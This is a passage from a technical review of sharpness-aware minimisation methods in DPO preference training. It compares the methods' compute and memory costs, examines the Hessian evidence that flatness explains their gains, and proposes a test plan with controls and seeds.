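Luo and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR with four pairs per GPU and measured about 2–3% extra time for logits-SAM. The increase in peak memory was negligible.

Logits-SAM adds little time to a DPO step because it reuses the hidden states. The first loss adds only a forward computation through the output layer and a gradient for that layer's weights. Each takes about as much compute as one forward pass through the layer, which holds 4.64% of the model's weights, so together they add about $2 \times 0.0464$, or 0.093, of a forward pass through the full model. That is 2.3% of the compute in a DPO step with a live reference model and 3.1% in one with stored reference outputs.

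The same formula gives an estimated overhead of about 1% for Mistral-7B, whose output layer holds 1.81% of the weights, and 10–13% for Gemma-2B, whose shared embedding and output matrix holds about a fifth of them. Logits-SAM therefore adds the least overhead to large models with small vocabularies.

The perturbation takes about 0.5 GB for Pythia-2.8B in 32-bit format. The logits can take more. For eight responses of 512 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, as in Llama 3, one set of 32-bit logits takes 2.1 GB. Code that keeps the logits from the first loss while computing the second holds two sets.

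Tuning the perturbation radius adds far more computation than the perturbation itself. Luo and colleagues tried three radii for each loss, so the search took about three times the computation of one ordinary DPO run, even though each run was only slightly slower.

### ShaPO's running times

ShaPO's buffer is tiny, at less than 0.1 GB for Llama-3-8B, but each perturbed step still needs two passes through the whole network. Yang and colleagues, who perturb only every fifth step, report these running times, in minutes, on two H100 GPUs:

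| Model | Batch size | DPO and its variants | ShaPO-T | ShaPO-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 128 | 16 | 21 (+31%) | 30 (+88%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 128 | 18 | 24 (+33%) | 35 (+94%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 46 | 89 (+93%) | 99 (+115%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 44 | 85 (+93%) | 95 (+116%) |

Based on the schedule, the expected overhead in training time is 15–20%. ShaPO-T's overhead was somewhat higher than that on the smaller models, and its training time nearly doubled on the larger ones.

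One possible explanation is in the printed algorithm, which computes the first gradient and the perturbation at every step and only then checks whether the step uses them. Four out of five perturbations would then be unused. If each first gradient required a full forward and backward pass, the overhead would be 75% with a live reference model, and Llama-3-8B would take about 80 minutes, fairly close to the measured 89. But the same code should take 28 minutes on Pythia-2.8B, where the measured time was only 21.

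Batch size may explain the difference between models. With the same data and number of epochs, a batch size of 32 means four times as many updates as a batch size of 128. Some work, such as copying and restoring weights, happens once per update and takes longer on larger models, regardless of batch size. After adding the predicted 15% to the DPO times, about 3 minutes remain unexplained on Llama-3.2-3B and 36 on Llama-3-8B. If the extra time were proportional to both the number of updates and the number of weights, it would be 10 times as long on the 8-billion-weight model, close to the observed ratio of 11. The figure for the smaller model is uncertain because the reported times are rounded to whole minutes.

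The cause is less likely to be that larger models train inefficiently in general. Ordinary DPO took 5.6 to 5.8 minutes per billion weights on all four models, so neither the smaller batch nor the larger model slowed it disproportionately.

ShaPO's code may do unnecessary work if it computes the first gradient on steps that don't need it, or copies all the weights when it perturbs only a few. Users can check quickly by timing perturbed and unperturbed steps separately. An unperturbed step should take as long as an ordinary DPO step, and a perturbed one at most 75% longer with a live reference model. If the extra work is avoidable, ShaPO-T on Llama-3-8B should take about 53 minutes instead of 89.

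ShaPO-R took 9 to 11 minutes longer than ShaPO-T on every model. This nearly constant difference is consistent with the time needed to run the reward model, which has 7 billion weights regardless of the size of the model being trained. At the speed of the DPO runs, one forward pass of a model that size over the data would take about 10 minutes. The responses never change, so a developer could score them once, store the scores, and avoid the extra time in later epochs and runs. Storing the scores would also free the 14 GB that the reward model occupies in 16-bit format.

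### Sparse and less frequent perturbations

Researchers have proposed many cheaper forms of SAM, mostly for image models and supervised fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues compared several of them on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on reasoning problems with a batch size of 2:

| Method | What it changes | Time for one epoch | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAM | – | 15,969 s | 51.3 GB |
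| RST | perturbs at a random half of the steps | 14,317 s (−10%) | 51.3 GB |
| ESAM | perturbs half the weights, using half the examples | 14,013 s (−12%) | 48.3 GB |
| SL-SAM | perturbs and updates only some layers | 12,690 s (−21%) | 47.4 GB |

Based on the number of passes, RST should cut training time by 25%, and it cut it by 22–23% on smaller models. The reduction here was only 10%, probably because AdamW updates take up a larger share of the time when a batch contains just two examples.

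SL-SAM, Cheng and colleagues' own method, randomly chooses a new set of layers at every step and freezes the rest. Layers with large gradients are more likely to be chosen, but any layer can be. When Cheng and colleagues removed the randomness and always chose the layers with the largest gradients, training on an image task failed to converge, and 137 of the 200 layers received no updates in the first epoch.

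On the Llama model, SL-SAM computed gradients for about 21% of the weights in each of its two passes, for a total of about 42% of the weight gradients AdamW computes. This doesn't make SL-SAM faster than AdamW, because both forward passes still run through the whole model and activation gradients must still flow back to the lowest active layer. In total, an SL-SAM step takes about 4.4 times as much compute as one forward pass, compared with 6 times for full SAM and 3 times for ordinary training. On the small image model, where Cheng and colleagues also timed AdamW, SL-SAM took 67% longer than AdamW.

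A sparse perturbation can be slower than a full one. SSAM-F, which perturbs half the weights, computes the full gradient before applying its mask. It took 5% longer than full SAM on the image model, and with the Llama model it didn't fit in an A100's memory.

After fine-tuning, the SAM variants' average scores ranged from 59.29 for full SAM to 59.36 for SL-SAM, while AdamW scored 59.04. The differences are too small to rank the variants, but they suggest that those that need less time or memory did no worse than full SAM on this task.

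### Reusing an earlier gradient

S²-SAM builds the perturbation from the previous step's gradient, so it needs no more passes than ordinary training, though it does need memory to store that gradient. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it did worse than the two-pass methods on every fine-tuning task.

That result agrees with earlier image-recognition experiments, where computing the perturbation on a different batch eliminated SAM's benefit. In DPO, the previous batch contains different preference pairs, so a perturbation computed from its gradient may barely lower the current batch's margins. A developer can measure this before training by comparing how much the perturbations from the previous and current batches lower the current batch's margins.

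SAMPa runs the two gradient computations in parallel. This shortens the elapsed time if spare processors are available, but it increases memory use.

### Low-rank adapters

With LoRA, SAM can perturb just the small added matrices, so it needs little extra memory. *Bi-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this on Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary LoRA used 23.69 GB and took 8.93 seconds per step. Adding SAM raised memory use only to 24.00 GB but increased the time per step by 115%, to 19.23 seconds.

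Perturbing the adapters has a drawback. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are the small matrices. Changing them by $\epsilon_B$ and $\epsilon_A$ changes the combined weights by approximately

$$B\epsilon_A + \epsilon_B A$$

The perturbation can move the weights only in directions that $B$ and $A$ already allow, so SAM finds the worst case among a small subset of the possible weight changes. If a developer wants protection against later full fine-tuning, that subset may leave out the changes that matter.

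Bi-LoRA adds a second pair of matrices to represent the perturbation:

$$\min_{B_1,A_1}\;\max_{\|B_2A_2\|_F\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}(W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for both pairs of LoRA matrices. The optimiser updates the first pair to lower the loss and the second to raise it, then shrinks the second if its total size exceeds $\rho$. After training, the developer discards the second pair. A step took 9.71 seconds, 9% longer than a step of ordinary LoRA, and used 24.32 GB of memory.

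Like S²-SAM, Bi-LoRA perturbs the weights with information from earlier batches, but it did well in supervised fine-tuning. When Llama-2-7B was trained on mathematics, its accuracy on GSM8K was 58.2% with LoRA, 59.2% with SAM on the adapters and 60.3% with Bi-LoRA. The extra matrices alone don't explain the gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, training both pairs of matrices to reduce the loss gave an average score of 49.9 on four instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for LoRA and 51.2 for Bi-LoRA.

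Adding random noise to the weights is simpler still. On Qwen2.5-14B, adding it to the full weights during LoRA training gave an average score of 65.64, compared with 65.63 for SAM on the adapters and 64.81 for plain LoRA. Bi-LoRA scored higher than all three, at 66.61. Random noise needed only one gradient computation per step, so it would be a useful low-compute baseline for any SAM experiment with adapters.

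In DPO, developers who obtain the reference outputs by switching off the adapter would have to switch off both of Bi-LoRA's pairs of matrices.

### Costs side by side

Logits-SAM and ShaPO have been tested on preference pairs, and Fan and colleagues tested full SAM on NPO. The language-model experiments with SL-SAM and Bi-LoRA described here used supervised fine-tuning, so the speed results should transfer to DPO more readily than the accuracy results. Times are relative to ordinary training with the same loss or adapter, unless the table gives another baseline.

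| Method | Weights perturbed | Extra passes | Time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAM | all | one forward and backward per step | +75% to +100% (count) | 11 GB for 2.8 billion weights |
| Logits-SAM | output matrix | output layer only | +2–3% on Pythia-2.8B | about 0.5 GB, plus any duplicate logits |
| ShaPO-T | about 1% of neurons | one forward and backward every fifth step, by its schedule | +31% to +93% | under 0.1 GB for the perturbation |
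| ShaPO-R | about 1% of neurons | as ShaPO-T, plus a reward-model forward pass | +88% to +116% | as ShaPO-T, plus 14 GB for a live reward model |
| SL-SAM | a changing set of layers | one forward and a partial backward per step | 21% less than full SAM on Llama-3.2-3B | 8% lower peak than full SAM |
| S²-SAM | all | none | about the same (count) | one stored gradient |
| SAM on LoRA | adapter matrices | one forward and backward per step | +115% on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 GB |
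| Bi-LoRA | a second adapter | none | +9% on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 GB |

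## Testing whether flatness explains the gains

Better scores from a model trained with SAM than from one trained without it are evidence that the method works, but whether it works by finding flatter minima is a separate question. Foret and colleagues presented the two claims together when they introduced SAM, and papers on preference training usually do the same. A developer who expects the model to withstand later changes to its weights is relying on the claim about flatness, while one who only wants better answers can ignore it.

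To support the flatness explanation, an experiment must show that the perturbation lowers sharpness when nothing else changes, and that lower sharpness causes the better scores. For DPO, the main published evidence is two small sets of Hessian measurements, one for logits-SAM and one for ShaPO.

### Estimating the trace and the largest eigenvalue

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. But the standard estimates of sharpness need only the Hessian's products with vectors. Software can compute the product with a vector $v$ by differentiating the inner product of the gradient and $v$, which takes roughly as much work as computing two ordinary gradients.

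The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. If each entry of $v$ is randomly 1 or −1, then

$$\operatorname{tr}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[v^{\top}Hv\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+\sigma z)\big] - L(\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

The first formula gives an estimate by averaging over random vectors. The second uses Gaussian noise $z$ and needs only forward passes. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses finite-size noise in this way and reports that the resulting measure can explain generalisation quite differently from the Hessian.

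One can estimate the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian and rescaling it each time. The vector turns towards the most curved direction. In the earlier two-weight example, with curvatures of 100 and 1, multiplying a vector with equal components just once gives an estimate of 99.99. Large networks need more repetitions because many of their eigenvalues are close together.

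DPO complicates estimates of both the trace and the largest eigenvalue because its Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. A Hessian with eigenvalues of 10 and −2 has a trace of 8, and one with eigenvalues of 10 and −4 has a trace of 6, although both have the same upward curvature. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative.

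Neither Luo and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues state which estimator they used, so readers can't tell how much of any difference might be estimation error. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces critical sharpness, an alternative that takes less compute. It needs fewer than ten forward passes once the direction of the weight update is known, and the paper applies it to OLMo-2 models of up to 7 billion weights.

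### The Hessian traces for logits-SAM

After training Mistral-7B, Luo and colleagues measured the trace of the parameter Hessian, which is taken over the weights, and the trace of the logit Hessian from their theory.

| Trace | AdamW | Logits-SAM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Hessian | 13,370 | 11,860 | −11.3% |
| Logit Hessian | 273 | 259 | −5.3% |

Logits-SAM reportedly converges to a flatter solution. The comparison keeps the base loss and the other settings fixed, which is its main strength, but the differences are small and come from one model.

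The logit trace also has a simpler interpretation. For the ordinary cross-entropy loss on one token, the trace is

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

This per-token trace is always below 1, so under that loss a figure of 273 must be a sum over hundreds of tokens. It is 0.46 for the earlier probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but only 0.10 for the more peaked 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04, so a lower trace means a more confident model. If Luo and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss from their theory, logits-SAM made the model slightly more confident than AdamW did. The trace can't distinguish extra confidence in the tokens of preferred responses, which would fit their account, from extra confidence in the model's own top choices, which would contradict it.

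If they used the DPO loss instead, larger margins could have lowered both traces. Reporting the loss and the average margin next to each trace would settle this.

### The eigenvalues for ShaPO

Yang and colleagues report the largest Hessian eigenvalue for four versions of Llama-3-8B and describe the loss as progressively flatter along the safety-linked weights:

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Win rate |
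|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.23 | 42.82% |
| DPO | 14.95 | 69.19% |
| Dr. DPO | 9.50 | 82.50% |
| ShaPO-T | 6.25 | 85.45% |

The eigenvalue falls from 14.95 with plain DPO to 6.25 with ShaPO-T, but this probably reflects a change in the loss function as well as the perturbation. The ShaPO-T row has the headline win rate, and the version that achieved it appears to build on Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO, which perturbs nothing, accounts for 63% of the fall in the eigenvalue and 82% of the rise in the win rate. The perturbation explains at most the rest of the fall in the eigenvalue, from 9.50 to 6.25.

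For their ablation, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with plain DPO plus the selective perturbation, but they report no eigenvalue for that model. Measuring it would take little work and would give a cleaner comparison.

Growing margins could produce the whole pattern, because they shrink the logistic part of DPO's curvature, which is proportional to $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$ for a margin $m$. If the untrained model is the reference, all pairs have the same margin, and the margin's sensitivity to the weights never changes, then margins of about 1.5, 2.1 and 2.6 would give the three lower eigenvalues. ShaPO's margins grew at least as fast as those of the best baselines, so its lower eigenvalue could reflect only further progress on the training loss.

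Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect flat solutions to generalise. Apart from a term for the unselected weights, their bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data grows as

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_S \times \text{sharpness}}{\rho^2 n}}$$

where $d_S$ is the number of selected weights and $n$ the number of training pairs. With 19 million weights, 30,000 pairs, the reported eigenvalue of 6.25 and the bound's unstated constant set to 1, this comes to about 44. The proof assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so a bound of that size rules nothing out.

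### Rescaling the weights

The rescaling problem that complicates the choice of radius also affects measurements of sharpness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) examines networks with rectified units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into 0. Multiplying one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ doesn't change the output, but it divides the curvature along the first layer's weights by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the curvature along the second layer's by $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 10$, the curvature along the second layer's weights becomes 100 times as large. The paper proves that the Hessian of any minimum with some curvature can be made arbitrarily large this way without affecting generalisation.

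The rescaling objection is serious for two unrelated models but much weaker for two short fine-tuning runs from the same starting point. To lower the output layer's trace by 11% through rescaling alone, the hidden states would have to shrink by 6% and the output weights grow by 6%, which is a change of 0.0012 for a typical weight of 0.02. At the learning rate Luo and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, 500 AdamW steps would move a weight by roughly 0.00025 at most. The logit Hessian avoids the problem because rescaling doesn't change the logits.

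For other comparisons, a common remedy is adaptive sharpness, which corrects for the scale of individual weights, as ASAM does. But transformers have symmetries beyond the scale of individual weights. For example, multiplying an attention head's value matrix by any invertible matrix and its output matrix by the inverse leaves the head's function unchanged. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that a meaningful sharpness measure for transformers must treat all such equivalent weight settings as a single point.

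Adaptive sharpness corrects for parameter scale but still depends on the model's confidence. Once a classifier gets every training example right, enlarging its logits pushes both its cross-entropy loss and its adaptive sharpness towards zero.

### Sharpness as a predictor in fine-tuned transformers

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, compared adaptive sharpness with test error in several collections of trained models. The most relevant collection contains BERT models, an early type of language model, fine-tuned on the same sentence-comparison task and differing only in random seed. They did about equally well on ordinary test examples, but their error on one set of unusual examples ranged from 45% to 95%. Across 50 of these models, the rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, where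 1 would mean that error always rose with sharpness.

Among 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, the flatter ones made more errors on sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of image. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. A higher learning rate tends to give a flatter solution, but in fine-tuning it also erases more of what the model learned in pretraining. If a preference-training experiment changes the effective learning rate along with the perturbation, researchers could mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

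Some studies do support a link between sharpness and generalisation. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) treats rescaled networks as pathological cases and cites an earlier study in which sharpness measures were among the best of more than 40 predictors of generalisation. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) found a strong correlation between sharpness and validation loss on three small image datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found strong correlations for ResNets on CIFAR-10, but only among models trained with the same data augmentation. When they pooled all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. The favourable evidence comes mostly from small image tasks, so it is a poor guide to language models.

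A better defence of SAM is that it lowers sharpness deliberately, whereas these studies compare models whose sharpness varied for other reasons. A weak correlation across seeds therefore doesn't prove that lowering sharpness on purpose is useless, but it does mean that a lower eigenvalue alone is no reason to expect a better model.

### When equally flat solutions differ

SAM can also find good solutions for reasons unrelated to flatness. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, showed this in two-layer networks small enough to analyse. Each input was a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct answer was the product of the first two numbers. They measured sharpness by the Hessian trace and ran SAM with one example per batch.

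The outcome depended on small changes to the network:

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | yes | yes |
| With bias terms | no | no |
| With simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

A network with bias terms, which are constants added to each neuron's input, can be as flat as possible while memorising its training examples and failing on every other input. Such solutions also exist in networks with layer normalisation, yet SAM reached one that generalises. Flatness can't explain that result, because both kinds of solution are equally flat.

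These are toy networks, but modern language models do use normalisation layers. Baek and colleagues' image experiments also suggest that flatness doesn't fully explain SAM's benefits, since they traced much of SAM's resistance to label noise to how training proceeds rather than to the final solution. In DPO, changes in the relative weights of the preference pairs could similarly explain some of the gains.

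### Worst-case directions in language models

The contrast between worst-case and random perturbations seen in agent training also appears in larger models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) perturbed three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and measured their scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. In random directions, the scores hardly changed within a certain distance, a region Chen and colleagues call a basin, and collapsed beyond it. For the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions are stable when the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. Over the whole model, that noise has a length of more than 800, at least 16,000 times a SAM radius of 0.05.

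They then searched for the worst direction with gradient steps. All the scores collapsed at the shortest distance they plotted.

Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. When Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B towards a version that its developers had trained further, it behaved much as it did under random noise. The stable region was narrower in the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. In the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while the model's other abilities survived.

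These results show that a single sharpness figure captures little about a model's sharpness. The trace reflects the average curvature over random directions, and the largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the sharpest direction, but a developer concerned about later fine-tuning needs the curvature along the path that fine-tuning will take. Watts and colleagues measured this for SAM in pretraining and linked lower curvature in that direction to less forgetting, but SAM didn't reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on MusicPile, a music dataset. They leave preference optimisation as an open question.

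The basins also appear only in scores that count answers as right or wrong. Measures based on likelihood change smoothly, so a model's answers can stay the same while its loss rises. A lower Hessian trace for the DPO loss therefore doesn't establish that the model's safety behaviour has a wider basin.

### A test plan

The first part of the plan tests whether the method improves the model at all. The table lists the necessary checks and whether the two main papers include them.

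| Check | ShaPO | Logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Same base loss with and without the perturbation | yes in ablations, but the headline results also include plain DPO as a baseline | yes |
| Equal compute | no, 31–116% more time for the same epochs | nearly, 2–3% more time, but with three radii tried |
| Learning rate retuned for each method | no | no |
| Random perturbation of equal length | no | no |
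| Several seeds | none reported | none reported |
| More than one judge | two for attack success, one for win rates | one per benchmark |
| General capability | no | instruction-following only |
| Refusals of harmless requests | no | no |
| Behaviour after later fine-tuning | no | no |

**Compute and learning rate.** The baseline should get whatever extra time the perturbation takes. On Llama-3-8B, Dr. DPO could have trained for nearly twice as long in the time ShaPO-T needed. The baseline should also get as many tuning runs as the SAM version. If a developer tries three radii for SAM, they should try three extra learning rates for the baseline. The learning rate should be tuned separately for each method because it directly affects sharpness. In pretraining, Watts and colleagues found that a larger peak learning rate reduced later forgetting even without SAM.

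**Random perturbations.** ShaPO's random control chose the neurons at random but still perturbed them along the gradient. A random direction is a different test. With $d$ weights, a random perturbation of length $\rho$ raises the loss on average by about

$$\frac{\rho^2\,\operatorname{tr}(H)}{2d}$$

If the reported trace of 13,370 covers all 7.2 billion weights of Mistral-7B, random noise of length 0.05 would raise the loss by only about two billionths. A run with this noise should match ordinary training. If it scores as well as SAM, something other than the perturbation's direction produced the gain, such as a difference in the code or a lucky seed. A second control should use noise strong enough to raise the loss as much as SAM's perturbation does. For a rise of 0.01, the noise would need a length of about 100, or 0.0012 per weight, by the same formula. This control matters because noise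 can be useful in itself. Chen and colleagues found that training a model to withstand Gaussian noise reduced forgetting, and in Liu and colleagues' LoRA experiments, noise did as well as SAM on the adapters.

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the difference between two methods with five runs each has a standard error of 0.63 points. Five runs are then enough to confirm the 4-point gain of logits-SAM on Arena-Hard, but not the half-point advantage of selective over uniform perturbation in ShaPO. A second judge should come from a different developer from the first, since judges from one company may share preferences.

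A knowledge test such as MMLU and a set of mathematics problems would reveal lost ability, and XSTest would reveal excessive refusals. One epoch of training on Alpaca would be a realistic test of whether safety survives later fine-tuning, because users could do the same without intending any harm. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which this training raised Llama-2-7B's share of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. The models compared should refuse equally often before this training, or one may end up safer simply because it started safer.

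If the gain survives these checks, the second part of the plan tests whether flatness causes it:

1. Save checkpoints throughout training and compare the two methods at equal average margins, using the same loss and the same held-out pairs for every measurement.
2. Report the trace, the largest eigenvalue and the logit trace, each with the estimator's error.
3. Lower the baseline's sharpness to the same level by another route, such as a higher learning rate, weight averaging or a penalty on the gradient's length.
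4. Fine-tune every model on the same new data and measure how the preference loss curves along the resulting weight change. The relative version of critical sharpness is designed for this kind of question, since it measures the curvature of one loss while training minimises another.

The third step is the most informative. If a baseline made equally flat by other means gains as much as the SAM model, flatness becomes a credible explanation. If it gains nothing, something other than flatness must explain SAM's gains, and the next experiments should vary the pair weights and the perturbed part of the Jacobian. If the two measures of sharpness disagree, claims about durability should rely on the curvature along the fine-tuning path.
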